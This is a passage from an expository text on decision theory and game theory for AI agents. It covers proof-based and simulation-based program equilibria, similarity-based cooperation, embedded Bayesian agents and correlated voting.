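When programs have different limits on proof length, one with a modest limit may face a much longer opponent and need extra length for proofs about its code. Critch therefore lets each program search for proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code, and requires G(ℓ) to be greater than 6 × f(2^ℓ). If f(k) is the square of log₂ k, for example, G(ℓ) must exceed 6ℓ², which is six million characters for an opponent 1,000 characters long. Any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other will cooperate will then cooperate with each other, once both limits are above some threshold. Critch proves that the threshold exists but does not calculate it.

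The programs cooperate without fully predicting each other. Each program determines what the other will output but almost nothing about how the other computes it. Neither traces the other's search through texts of up to 1,000 characters, of which there are more than 10³⁰¹ even with a two-symbol alphabet. The proof that they cooperate relies only on the rule that each program follows. It consists of a fixed part plus a few characters for writing the limit k, so raising k from a million to a trillion adds only about 20 binary digits each time k appears.

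Critch also imagines the two FairBots running in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment. Neither output affects the other, so a causal theorist could argue that either program would do better to print "defect". Critch replies that no program can defect while FairBot cooperates with it, so defecting can't produce this gain. This is the same dispute as the one over exact copies, except that the two outputs are now linked by a proof about the other program's rule.

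This dispute doesn't arise for the people who submit the programs. Submitting FairBot causes the opponent to read its code and respond to it, so even a CDT agent has reason to submit it. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) acknowledge in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that taking the submitters' point of view sidesteps the question of how the agent itself should reason. FairBot doesn't compare its options, so its success shows that a designer can build cooperation into a program, but not that a program that does compare its options would behave the same way.

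### Simulation that is sure to stop

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, gets much the same result with a program that doesn't use proofs. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates outright. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies that move. This resembles tit-for-tat, with outright cooperation as the opening move and simulations as the earlier rounds.

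When two of these programs meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first, and so on, but each run has a chance ε of ending the chain. The expected number of runs, including the original, is

ε + 2(1 − ε)ε + 3(1 − ε)²ε + … = 1/ε.

If ε is 1%, a chain averages 100 runs, and fewer than 1% of chains are longer than 500. The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies the one after it, so the two programs always cooperate.

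The cost is that the program sometimes cooperates with a defector. Against DefectBot, it gets 0 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 − ε, so it loses ε compared with defecting outright. DefectBot gets 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε. More generally, an opponent that cooperates with probability q gets

1 + 2ε + q(1 − 2ε),

so full cooperation is its best reply as long as ε is at most one half. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives a limit of two thirds for a version of the game in which cooperation is worth more. In practice, ε would be much smaller. Reducing it from 1% to 0.1% cuts the loss to a defector from 0.01 to 0.001, but increases the average number of runs from 100 to 1,000.

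*NicerBot*, a program discussed in *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, estimates the probability that its opponent will cooperate and then cooperates with a probability ε higher. It is not a best reply to itself, because an opponent that cooperates with probability 1 − ε still gets certain cooperation from it and earns 2 + ε, instead of the 2 it would earn by always cooperating. Oesterheld's program avoids this problem because any defection by the opponent makes it defect more often.

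Programs that rely on proof can also cooperate with programs that rely on simulation. FairBot cooperates with Oesterheld's program if it can prove that Oesterheld's program will cooperate. If FairBot cooperates, Oesterheld's program does too, either by chance or by copying FairBot. A proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates would therefore make that program cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. PrudentBot needs a small change, because Oesterheld's program occasionally cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot must accept opponents that defect against DefectBot with a probability of, say, at least 95%. The table shows what each program gets in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, with ε at 1%.

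| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a FairBot | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Oesterheld's simulator | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.99 |

### More players and joint simulations

Separate simulations become a problem with three players. If every program runs both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. This average is more than one for any ε below one half, so the runs may multiply forever. A program could simulate just one randomly chosen opponent, but if that opponent defected, it might be unclear whom to punish, because the opponent might be defecting only in response to the third player's defection in its own simulation.

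Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by letting all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to determine how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game came before its own. A program in the first round acts immediately. A program in a later round simulates all the players in every earlier round, giving them the sequence without its first few numbers, and then responds to the whole history. Every simulation is in an earlier round than the program that started it, so the process stops.

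With shared random numbers, simulation-based programs can sustain any average payoffs the players could achieve together, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold them to. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, these programs cannot sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's exact-copy programs can. They can still sustain cooperation in some three-player games, including ones in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to everybody's payoff whatever the others do. It is not known which outcomes they can sustain in general.

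In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), the players watch one simulation together instead of each running their own. A device shows them a simulation of their own situation, in which the simulated players are also watching a simulation, and so on. At each level there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device runs no simulation and the players at that level must act immediately. The players one level up see what happened and then act, and this repeats up to the real players, whose actions alone determine the payoffs.

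Suppose both players cooperate unless they have seen a defection. A player who has seen only cooperation cannot tell whether it is real or simulated. With probability 1% it is real, and defecting raises its payoff from 2 to 3. Otherwise it is simulated, and the players in the layers above see the defection and stop cooperating, so the real payoff falls from 2 to 1. The expected payoff from defecting is therefore 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02, compared with 2 from cooperating. Cooperation is stable as long as the chance of being simulated is at least one half. A single layer of simulation would not work, because anyone who had watched it would know they were real and would defect.

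Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the game repeatedly, with the chance of simulation replacing the weight players give to the next round. They stress that it does not depend on one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent can cooperate too, because the real players see the simulated player's act and are affected by it. The simulated player must care about the real payoff, as in Neal's argument about a conscious simulation. It must also be unable to tell that it is simulated, and a capable agent might find an experiment that reveals this.

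### Too many equilibria and too few proofs

Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both people submit DefectBot, neither gains by switching to another program. Joint simulation can also sustain unfair outcomes, as when one player threatens to defect forever unless the other agrees to be the only one cooperating in every tenth round. To settle on one outcome, players would have to bargain or share some reason to expect it. Duclaux and colleagues found three groups of equilibria for a library of eight programs, with mutual cooperation probabilities of 1, 11/18 and 0. Every population they simulated with these programs reached full cooperation. This result is encouraging, but it covers only eight hand-picked programs in a game whose cooperative outcome is obvious and fair.

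The programs must also have enough logic in common. Two FairBots can use different proof systems as long as both systems can prove everything in some shared core that is strong enough for the six-line argument. Barasz and colleagues note that this works even if one FairBot assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent and the other assumes that it is not. But a false axiom leaves a program open to exploitation. For example, suppose an opponent cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves a contradiction and otherwise defects. A FairBot that assumes Peano arithmetic is inconsistent can prove that this opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates, and the opponent defects.

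Limits on proof length cause a subtler problem, because it may take a long proof to show that a short one does not exist. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof, of up to k characters, that it will defect, and cooperates if it finds one. Finding the proof would make the claim false, so a sound system cannot contain such a proof. The search therefore fails and the program defects, which makes the claim true but unprovable in k characters or fewer. If an opponent cooperates only because a search of its own has failed, FairBot must prove that failure within FairBot's length limit, and whether it can depends on an unsolved problem about the lengths of proofs. PrudentBot also relies on proofs that searches fail when it checks how its opponent treats DefectBot. It can move to a stronger system when proof length is unlimited, but this doesn't help when length is limited.

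### Spurious proofs about one's own act

An agent that uses proofs to compare its options can be misled by a proof that contains no error. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent may take either a $5 note or a $10 note. Let P be the claim "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". Suppose the agent first searches for a proof of P, and takes the $5 if it finds one.

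If it found such a proof, it would take the $5 and get $5, so the first half of P would be true. The second half would also be true, because its condition, that the agent takes the $10, would be false. A proof of P would thus make P true. The agent's code is enough to prove this, so Löb's theorem implies that P has a proof. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

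Spurious proofs arise through the same mechanism that lets FairBots cooperate. Löb's theorem makes a claim provable whenever proving it would lead a program to make it true, whether or not the result is good for the program. Nesov's rule for blocking spurious proofs helps an agent with limited time only if the agent finds that the rule applies before it acts on such a proof.

FairBot avoids the trap because it looks only for proofs about its opponent. A program from later work also considers its own action, and cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate". If the program defected, this claim would be true whatever the opponent did. But finding a proof of the claim makes the program cooperate, so the opponent must then cooperate too. Oesterheld shows that this program cooperates with FairBot, PrudentBot and his own simulator. An agent can therefore reason safely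 about its own action in some cases, if finding a proof about that action makes the agent take it. Nobody has extended this to a general method for comparing options.

### Code that is hard to read

The proof-based programs all need opponents whose code they can reason about. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, whereas a simulator only has to run it. Reading code superficially can be worse than not reading it at all. Oesterheld told Filan about an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. As he remembered it, the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

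Duclaux and colleagues prove that partial information about a program helps only if it reveals something about how the program will act. Suppose each player could always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player wants. Then, if players do not randomize over programs, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game without code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means mutual defection.

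They also tested their eight programs with partial information. Each program received only probabilities for which of the eight it was facing, and cooperated if it was likely enough to be facing one it would normally cooperate with. When the required probability was 80% and the signals were based on the programs' behavior, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed if the signals removed 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent, but not if they removed 47%. At 48%, every simulated population reached that equilibrium. Programs that required certainty needed complete information. The exact thresholds depend on the choice of programs, but the results show that programs can cooperate despite considerable uncertainty about each other's code.

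Language models may make more code readable. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right for 88% of them when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and for 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Today's models are much stronger and would probably do better. But predicting how a program treats an unconditional cooperator is easier than predicting how it treats an opponent that is reading its code.

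In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play each other. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds. Before writing a new program, an agent could see its opponent's previous one. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, as the agents turned to simple strategies like tit-for-tat that respond to past moves. The switch was sensible because repeated play can sustain cooperation without any code reading, but for the same reason the experiment provides little evidence about whether language models would find something like FairBot for a single game. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models more directly, as approximate interpreters that read another agent's policy and respond to it.

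Language models can also write the proofs. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. The proofs concern programs a few lines long, and Duclaux and colleagues say much work remains before the theory applies to large neural networks.

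## Players who know only how similar they are

Two players who cannot read each other's code may still know roughly how alike they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can be enough for them to cooperate. In its "diff meta game", two people each submit a policy to play a game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma on their behalf. Each policy must choose its action based only on a single number that measures, perhaps with some error, how differently the two policies handle the decision. The number might come from a mediator who has inspected both policies, or from something the players can see themselves, such as a shared code base.

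The simplest policies cooperate if the number they receive is at or below a threshold and defect if it is above. The true difference between two such policies is the distance between their thresholds, and each policy receives that distance plus its own random error, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the players get 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If both thresholds are 1, neither number can exceed 1, so both policies always cooperate. Now suppose one player lowers her threshold to 1 − d, where d is at most one half.

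1. The true difference rises from 0 to d.
2. Her own policy cooperates only if d plus its error is at most 1 − d, so its probability of cooperating falls from 1 to 1 − 2d.
3. Her partner's policy cooperates only if d plus its error is at most 1, so its probability of cooperating falls from 1 to 1 − d.
4. In this game, her partner's cooperation is worth 3 to her and her own defection is worth 1, whatever the other player does. Her payoff is therefore 3(1 − d) + 2d = 3 − d.

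She loses d by becoming less cooperative, and she loses even more with a larger cut. Raising her threshold above 1 doesn't help either, because her policy already always cooperates and the difference between their policies makes her partner cooperate less. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for both players to set their thresholds to 1. If she cooperates less, her partner's cooperation falls only half as much as hers, but this deters her because his cooperation is worth three times what she gains by defecting. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma it is worth only twice as much, so lowering her threshold slightly would leave her payoff at exactly 2.

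Thresholds above 1 would be too lenient. If both were 1.2, she could lower hers to 1, and her partner would still always cooperate while she defected a fifth of the time and earned 3.2. Some error in the number is useful. Without it, if both thresholds were 1, she could lower hers to one third. The difference of two thirds would be above her threshold and below her partner's, so she would defect against a partner who was certain to cooperate and get 4. Without error, only two thresholds of exactly 0 sustain cooperation, and such policies are as unforgiving as CliqueBot. With error, a small difference between policies creates a small risk of defection, so neither player can gain by being slightly less cooperative.

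How often the players cooperate also depends on the shape of the error distribution. Oesterheld and colleagues show that in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, if the error has a single most likely value, the players' common threshold cannot exceed that value. If the distribution is a bell curve, they therefore cooperate at most half the time. They can cooperate more often if cooperation is worth more. With the payoffs of 3 and 4 used above, a threshold one standard deviation above the average error is stable, and both players cooperate 84% of the time.

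### Which outcomes a similarity number can support

In principle, a similarity number can support as many outcomes as full access to code. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that in any game, if an outcome gives each player at least the lowest payoff the other player can force on them, some measure of difference makes that outcome a Nash equilibrium of the diff meta game. The measure can simply be 0 if both players submitted the intended policies and 1 otherwise. Each policy then plays its part in the outcome if the number is 0 and punishes the other player if it is 1.

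The proof uses a measure chosen to fit the outcome, and that measure may have little to do with similarity. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, such a measure can support an outcome in which one player always cooperates and gets about 1.33, while the other defects a third of the time and gets about 2.33. But the measure must count these two different policies as identical, and count one of them as different from an exact copy of itself.

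More natural measures rule out such lopsided outcomes. Suppose that no pair of policies looks more similar than a policy and its copy, that the measure treats the two players alike, and that a player can look as different as possible from her partner whatever she intends to do. Suppose too that the game is symmetric and that each player's act adds a fixed amount to each payoff, as in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that both players then get the same payoff in every Pareto-optimal equilibrium, meaning one where no other equilibrium makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Otherwise the player getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

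This is an advantage over programs that read each other's code, which can sustain many unfair outcomes. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and in the threshold example every shared threshold between 0 and 1 is one too. The theorem also does not cover games in which the effect of one player's action depends on the other's. In Dai's game for two copies, which is one of these, a policy that does the same as its twin earns nothing.

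### Learning to respond to similarity

To test whether learning would lead to cooperation, Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a harder version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each network had to produce a mathematical function rather than choose between two moves, and the closer its function was to a given target, the more it cooperated. Each network scored −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both fully defected. The networks took turns updating, each to improve its score against the current version of the other.

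In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks ended up near mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. This is unsurprising, because a network gains by responding to similarity only if its opponent already does so, and otherwise does best by defecting.

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore first trained each network separately to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. The networks learned to cooperate when the number was low and to defect more as it rose. When pairs of these networks then trained against each other, 26 of 28 pairs settled into partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation, and payoffs within a pair differed by only 0.04 on average. However, the networks had cooperated almost fully before they were paired, and they soon became less cooperative.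 Learning to tell a copy from a random opponent may also prepare a network poorly for an opponent trained to exploit cooperators.

### When the other player may change course too

In the diff meta game, people choose policies before anyone knows how similar the players are. An agent that already knows its similarity to the other player has to choose an act instead. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for this case, mainly to describe how language models respond to similarity scores.

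Their rule applies to symmetric games in which every player follows the same strategy s. A player who considers switching to another strategy s′ supposes that the other player will make the same switch with probability b, and will otherwise keep to s. The strategy s is a similarity equilibrium if no switch looks profitable on this supposition. For two players, this means that for every s′,

u(s, s) ≥ b × u(s′, s′) + (1 − b) × u(s′, s),

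where u gives a player's payoff from its own strategy, listed first, and the other player's. If b is 0, the other player never follows, and the condition is that of an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If b is 1, the two always move together, and s must be the best strategy for both to share.

In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both players cooperate and get 2. A player who switches to defection expects

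b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b,

so cooperation is stable if 2 ≥ 3 − 2b, that is, if b is at least one half. Now suppose both defect and get 1. A player who switches to cooperation expects

b × 2 + (1 − b) × 0 = 2b,

so defection is stable only if b is at most one half. Above one half, the only similarity equilibrium is mutual cooperation, and below it the only one is mutual defection.

More generally, if the other player's cooperation is worth G times what a player gains by defecting, cooperation requires b to be at least 1/G. That minimum is one half in the standard game, one fifth if mutual cooperation pays 5 and lone defection 6, and one tenth if they pay 10 and 11. The threshold example of the diff meta game fits the same formula. The partner's policy there reduced cooperation by half as much as the player's own did, so b was 1/2, and cooperation was stable only if G was at least 2.

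The number b differs from how often the two players make the same choice, though the two are easy to confuse. Two players who would defect against anyone always make the same choice, but neither would follow the other into cooperation. If the other player instead follows with probability one half and otherwise tosses a coin, the two match 75% of the time, which is also the accuracy at which EDT starts to recommend taking one box when the large prize is twice the small one. An agent that hears it is "70% similar" to another therefore needs to know what that percentage measures. If two agents agree on 95% of test questions because the questions have known answers, their agreement is little evidence about b.

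### More than two players

With n players, the other n − 1 all have to follow. If each does so independently with probability b, the probability that they all follow is b to the power n − 1. At b = 0.9, this is 90% for two players, 81% for three and about 39% for ten.

Kundu and colleagues use this probability to guarantee a minimum payoff in any similarity equilibrium. Let R be the gap between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. In equilibrium, the player gets at least as much as it would if everybody followed any other single strategy, minus

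R × (1 − bⁿ⁻¹).

The guarantee is strong when b is close to 1 and weakens quickly as players join. But it is calculated by assuming the worst outcome whenever even one player fails to follow. How much harder cooperation actually becomes with more players depends on the value of partial cooperation.

In a public goods game, each player can contribute 1 to a pool. Somebody multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. A player who decides to contribute therefore gets back 1.5/n from its own contribution and the same again from each player who follows. Contributing pays if

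(1.5/n) × (1 + (n − 1)b) > 1.

With three players, b must again exceed one half. The required similarity rises as the group grows but never goes above two thirds, because every extra contribution helps.

Suppose instead that a project costs each contributor 1 and pays everyone 2 only if everyone contributes. Universal contribution is stable however similar the players are, because the project fails if anyone withdraws. But if nobody is contributing, a player has reason to start only if bⁿ⁻¹ × 2 exceeds 1. The table compares the two games.

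| Players | Chance that all the others follow, at b = 0.9 | b needed in the public goods game | b needed to start the all-or-nothing project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 81% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 39% | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.66 | 0.99 |

Assuming that the others follow independently is also pessimistic in some cases. If 99 of the players are copies of one program, they will all follow or all refuse, and the chance that everybody follows is b, however many copies there are.

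### Games in which no strategy is stable

Every game with finitely many players and actions has a Nash equilibrium, but some have no similarity equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues give the example of a game like rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2, the loser gets −2, and both get 1 if they tie. This game has no similarity equilibrium for any b strictly between 0 and 1.

Suppose both players choose rock and get 1. A player who switches to paper gets 2 if the other keeps to rock and 1 if the other follows, which averages 2 − b and is more than 1. The same reasoning applies if both choose paper or both choose scissors. If both instead choose at random, each averages one third. A player who switches to always playing rock still averages one third if the other keeps choosing at random, but gets 1 if the other follows, so switching is better for any b above 0. Kundu and colleagues prove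 that a player can also gain by switching away from any other mixture.

Something like this can happen in more ordinary games. In one of their examples, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. If one seller switches to a new price, the other makes the same switch with probability b. When both charge 2, a seller that switches to 5 expects 5b, so the low price is stable only if b is at most 0.4. When both charge 5, a seller that switches to 4 expects 6 − 2b, so the high price is stable only if b is at least 0.5. When b is between 0.4 and 0.5, no price or mixture of prices is stable.

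Symmetric games with two players and two actions always have a similarity equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues also prove that if the best strategy for exact copies is better than every alternative by a clear enough margin, it is the only equilibrium once b is close enough to 1. The theory is thus more informative about near-copies than about agents that merely resemble each other.

### Agents that have to infer the similarity

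Agents often aren't given a similarity score and have to judge from experience how alike they are. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that do this as part of ordinary prediction.

A standard Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses about its environment, updates those probabilities on what it observes, and chooses the acts with the best predicted results. None of its hypotheses is about its own decision-making. The "embedded Bayesian agents" of Meulemans and colleagues have hypotheses about whole universes that contain both the agent and its surroundings. They also predict their own actions and update on them. To evaluate an act, the agent supposes that it has taken the act, works out which universes this makes more likely, and predicts what would follow.

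When two players move at the same time, neither act causes the other in any of these universes. The agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in links the two acts. If the agent thinks the other player may well follow the same policy, whatever that policy is, its own cooperation is evidence that the other player will cooperate. The agent does not need FDT's puzzling counterfactuals, because it is unsure which procedure it is running. But it isn't updateless, so it would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

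Meulemans and colleagues measure similarity by how much more probable an agent considers a particular combination of its own policy and its environment than it would if the two were unrelated. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has a certain policy, and the same chance that the other player has it. If the players' policies were unrelated, the chance that both have it would be 1 in a million. If the agent instead puts that chance at 1 in 2,000, the combination is 500 times as likely, which is a similarity of log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. An agent that treats its policy and environment as unrelated behaves exactly like a standard Bayesian agent.

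To show how similarity can emerge from play, Meulemans and colleagues describe two identical agents that play the standard Prisoner's Dilemma over and over but care only about the current round. Neither knows that they are identical. Each gives a probability α to the other being its exact copy, and otherwise thinks that the other's policy is a separate draw from the same pool of policies. Both begin by defecting. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from the pool would have defected in every round so far. If the agents are copies, a single draw explains both records, which has probability m. If they are not, it takes two draws, with probability m². By Bayes' theorem, the probability that they are copies is now

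α / (α + (1 − α) × m).

An agent cooperates once this probability exceeds one half, the same threshold as for b. Suppose, for example, that α is 10%, that 5% of the pool defects forever, and that half of the other remaining policies cooperate for the first time in each round. After three rounds of mutual defection, each agent thinks there is a 40% chance that they are copies. After four rounds the chance is just over 50%, so two copies cooperate from the fifth round on. But if 20% of the pool defects forever, the probability never rises above 36%, and two copies defect forever.

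The agents thus treat mutual defection as evidence that they could cooperate, which is sound if steady defectors are rare. If the other player is actually an ordinary defector, the agent loses little. It gets 0 instead of 1 in the round when it first cooperates, and this mismatch rules out the hypothesis that they are copies.

The outcome depends heavily on α. Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large, because a universe with two identical agents is simpler to describe than one with two different agents, and a reasonable prior favours simple universes. They prove that a standard prior of this kind always contains some positive amount of similarity. The proof supports taking copies seriously, but it doesn't show that α is large enough for cooperation. Each universe with two different agents takes longer to describe, but there are so many of them that together they may still be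 more probable.

### A grain of truth

Two agents cannot learn that they are similar if neither has considered the universe it is really in. An agent's beliefs have a "grain of truth" if they give positive probability to the true universe, including the agent's own behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues show that such an agent's predictions converge to the truth with probability 1, even if the other agents are still learning and changing.

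This condition is hard to meet for agents that model each other. Suppose agent 1 has a list of policies that agent 2 might follow, and uses it to work out its own best policy. Agent 2's list may not include this policy. Adding it changes agent 2's beliefs and therefore its best policy, which may now be missing from agent 1's list, and so on. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical ideal of an intelligent agent, has the same difficulty. It considers every environment that a program could produce, but no program can produce AIXI's behaviour, so it has no hypothesis for a world that contains another AIXI.

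In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and others found a way around this problem using what they called reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above some value, even if that program consults the same oracle. A program could query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above one half, and then output 1 only if the answer is no. This causes no contradiction, because the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly the value in question. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly one half and either answer is allowed.

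With such an oracle, an agent's hypotheses can include its own behaviour and universes that contain agents like itself. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their embedded agents then have a grain of truth. As an alternative to the oracle, they also construct a predictor that can consistently predict programs that use that same predictor. So, at least in theory, equals who cannot simulate each other can still come to predict each other correctly. No real agent could do this exactly, because no program can compute a reflective oracle, but a program can approximate some of these oracles increasingly well.

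### Embedded equilibria and dependency equilibria

If embedded agents learn to predict each other, they approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent follows the policy that is best by its own beliefs, judging every act by what it would be evidence for, and those beliefs correctly predict everything that actually happens. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in repeated games where everyone sees every move, provided they never consider any act impossible.

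If an agent is certain to cooperate in an exact equilibrium, the probability that the other player defects given that it defects is undefined. Giving defection a small probability ε, then letting ε shrink to zero, makes it defined. Suppose two twins both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. However small ε is, an agent that defects can be sure that its twin defects too, so cooperating is worth 2, defecting is worth 1, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If each agent instead defects independently with probability ε, then as ε shrinks, an agent that defects can expect the other to cooperate, and the value of defecting approaches 3. In both cases the agents are certain to cooperate in the limit, so we cannot tell from their behaviour which assumption is right.

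An embedded equilibrium settles this by assuming that everyone knows the true policies and a shared probability distribution over the universes that were possible, given how the agents are related. They might be kin, for example, or a designer might have required them to run the same program. Agents use this distribution to evaluate acts they are certain not to take. If all the embedded agents start with the same beliefs, as the identical agents in the repeated game do, their behaviour approaches an embedded equilibrium.

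Meulemans and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who proposed "dependency equilibria" in the early 2000s. A dependency equilibrium is a probability distribution over the players' joint acts. Each player evaluates an act by how the others are likely to act given that the player performs it, and every act with positive probability must be at least as good by this standard as any alternative. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both players cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the two mismatches has probability 1/8. Given that one player cooperates, the other cooperates with probability 3/4, so cooperating is worth 1.5. Given that one player defects, the other cooperates with probability 1/4, so defecting is also worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. Neither player has a reason to prefer either act, although in a Nash equilibrium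 both would defect. The players' acts match 75% of the time, which is the rate above which similarity favours cooperation.

In a correlated equilibrium, players coordinate by following private signals from a common source, such as a traffic light. Correlated equilibria do not allow cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who ignores its signal still expects the others to follow theirs.

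The subjective version of the equilibrium has a serious weakness when agents are also unsure how their rewards work. An agent might believe that any departure from its current policy would be disastrous, so it never departs and never learns that the belief is false. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for this reason, any set of deterministic policies can be a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. The same is true of the corresponding version of Nash equilibrium, so the problem does not come from reasoning about similarity. Still, we can predict little about such agents from the theory unless we also know their initial beliefs and how much they explore.

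### Whether similarity is mere correlation

A causal theorist will object that none of this gives a player a reason to cooperate, since defecting still yields 1 more whatever the other player does. On this view, b measures only what a player can learn from its own choice. Kundu and colleagues accept that a player who regards similarity as mere correlation will defect at any value of b. They offer similarity equilibrium as a description of behaviour and do not try to settle whether that behaviour is rational.

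Both similarity equilibrium and embedded equilibrium therefore need something like EDT to support cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues explicitly choose EDT because it allows more cooperation and because today's AI models estimate conditional probabilities, which EDT needs. These are good reasons to study such agents, but they do little to show that the agents' choices are rational. If their agents used CDT, they would update only on what they observed and not on the act they were considering, so two identical agents would keep defecting even after each became certain that the other was its copy.

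Under FDT, the evidential argument holds when b is the chance that both players run the same computation, but it may fail when the players are alike only because they learned from similar examples.

The diff meta game needs none of this, because submitting a less cooperative policy causes the partner's policy to cooperate less. As with FairBot, even a CDT agent would take that into account when choosing what to submit. The fairness theorem of Oesterheld and colleagues does not need EDT either. Nor do their training results, since each network adjusted its policy to the payoffs its policy would bring about. However, the number must describe the policies that will actually play. If a player could secretly replace her policy after the measurement, she would do best to defect. For the same reason, a CDT agent that could reconsider after receiving the number would defect, even if the number was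 0.

Cooperation alone does not show how an agent reasons. Meulemans and colleagues describe a standard Bayesian agent that considers two kinds of environment, one in which the other player has its own policy and one in which that player copies whatever the agent does. With the same initial probabilities as before, this agent starts to cooperate under the same condition as the embedded agents, but it does so because it wrongly believes that its cooperation causes the other player's. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (2026), by Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, reports that AI agents that plan ahead settle into stable cooperation in simple dilemmas, and attributes this to inferred similarity. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Za, Panos and Čuhel, found that language models cooperate as readily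 with a correlated stranger as with a correlated copy of themselves. Both findings fit evidential reasoning, but the same behaviour could also come from an agent that believed it was causing the other's choice.

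## Voters and distant strangers

A voter in a large election knows almost nothing about any particular stranger, and she has no code to read or similarity score to consult. She may still be fairly sure that many strangers decide whether to vote in roughly the way she does. If thousands of people are each slightly more likely to vote when she does, those small increases add up.

Suppose 10,000 people share her political views and are as undecided as she is about going to the polls. She thinks each of them is one percentage point more likely to vote if she votes than if she stays at home. If she votes, she should therefore expect

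10,000 × 0.01 = 100

further votes for her side. That figure is an average. It might mean about a hundred people scattered among the 10,000, or a 1% chance that all of them do as she does.

Suppose also that each vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election, that victory is worth $1,000,000 to her, and that voting takes time she values at $20. A CDT agent in her place values its vote at $1 and stays home. An EDT agent counts 101 votes, values them at about $101, and votes.

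The extra votes make voting worthwhile for her only because she ignores the time other people spend casting them. If she counts their time as well, 101 votes cost $2,020 and bring her $101, the same ratio as paying $20 for $1. A voter who cares about everybody can have a good reason to vote that doesn't depend on correlation. If victory is worth $100 to each of ten million people, a one-in-a-million chance of securing it is worth $1,000.

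### When opponents are correlated too

People on the other side may also decide similarly. Suppose 10,000 opponents are undecided about voting, and her voting makes each of them somewhat more likely to vote too.

| Rise in each opponent's chance of voting | Expected extra votes against her side | Net votes for her side, including her own |
|---|---|---|
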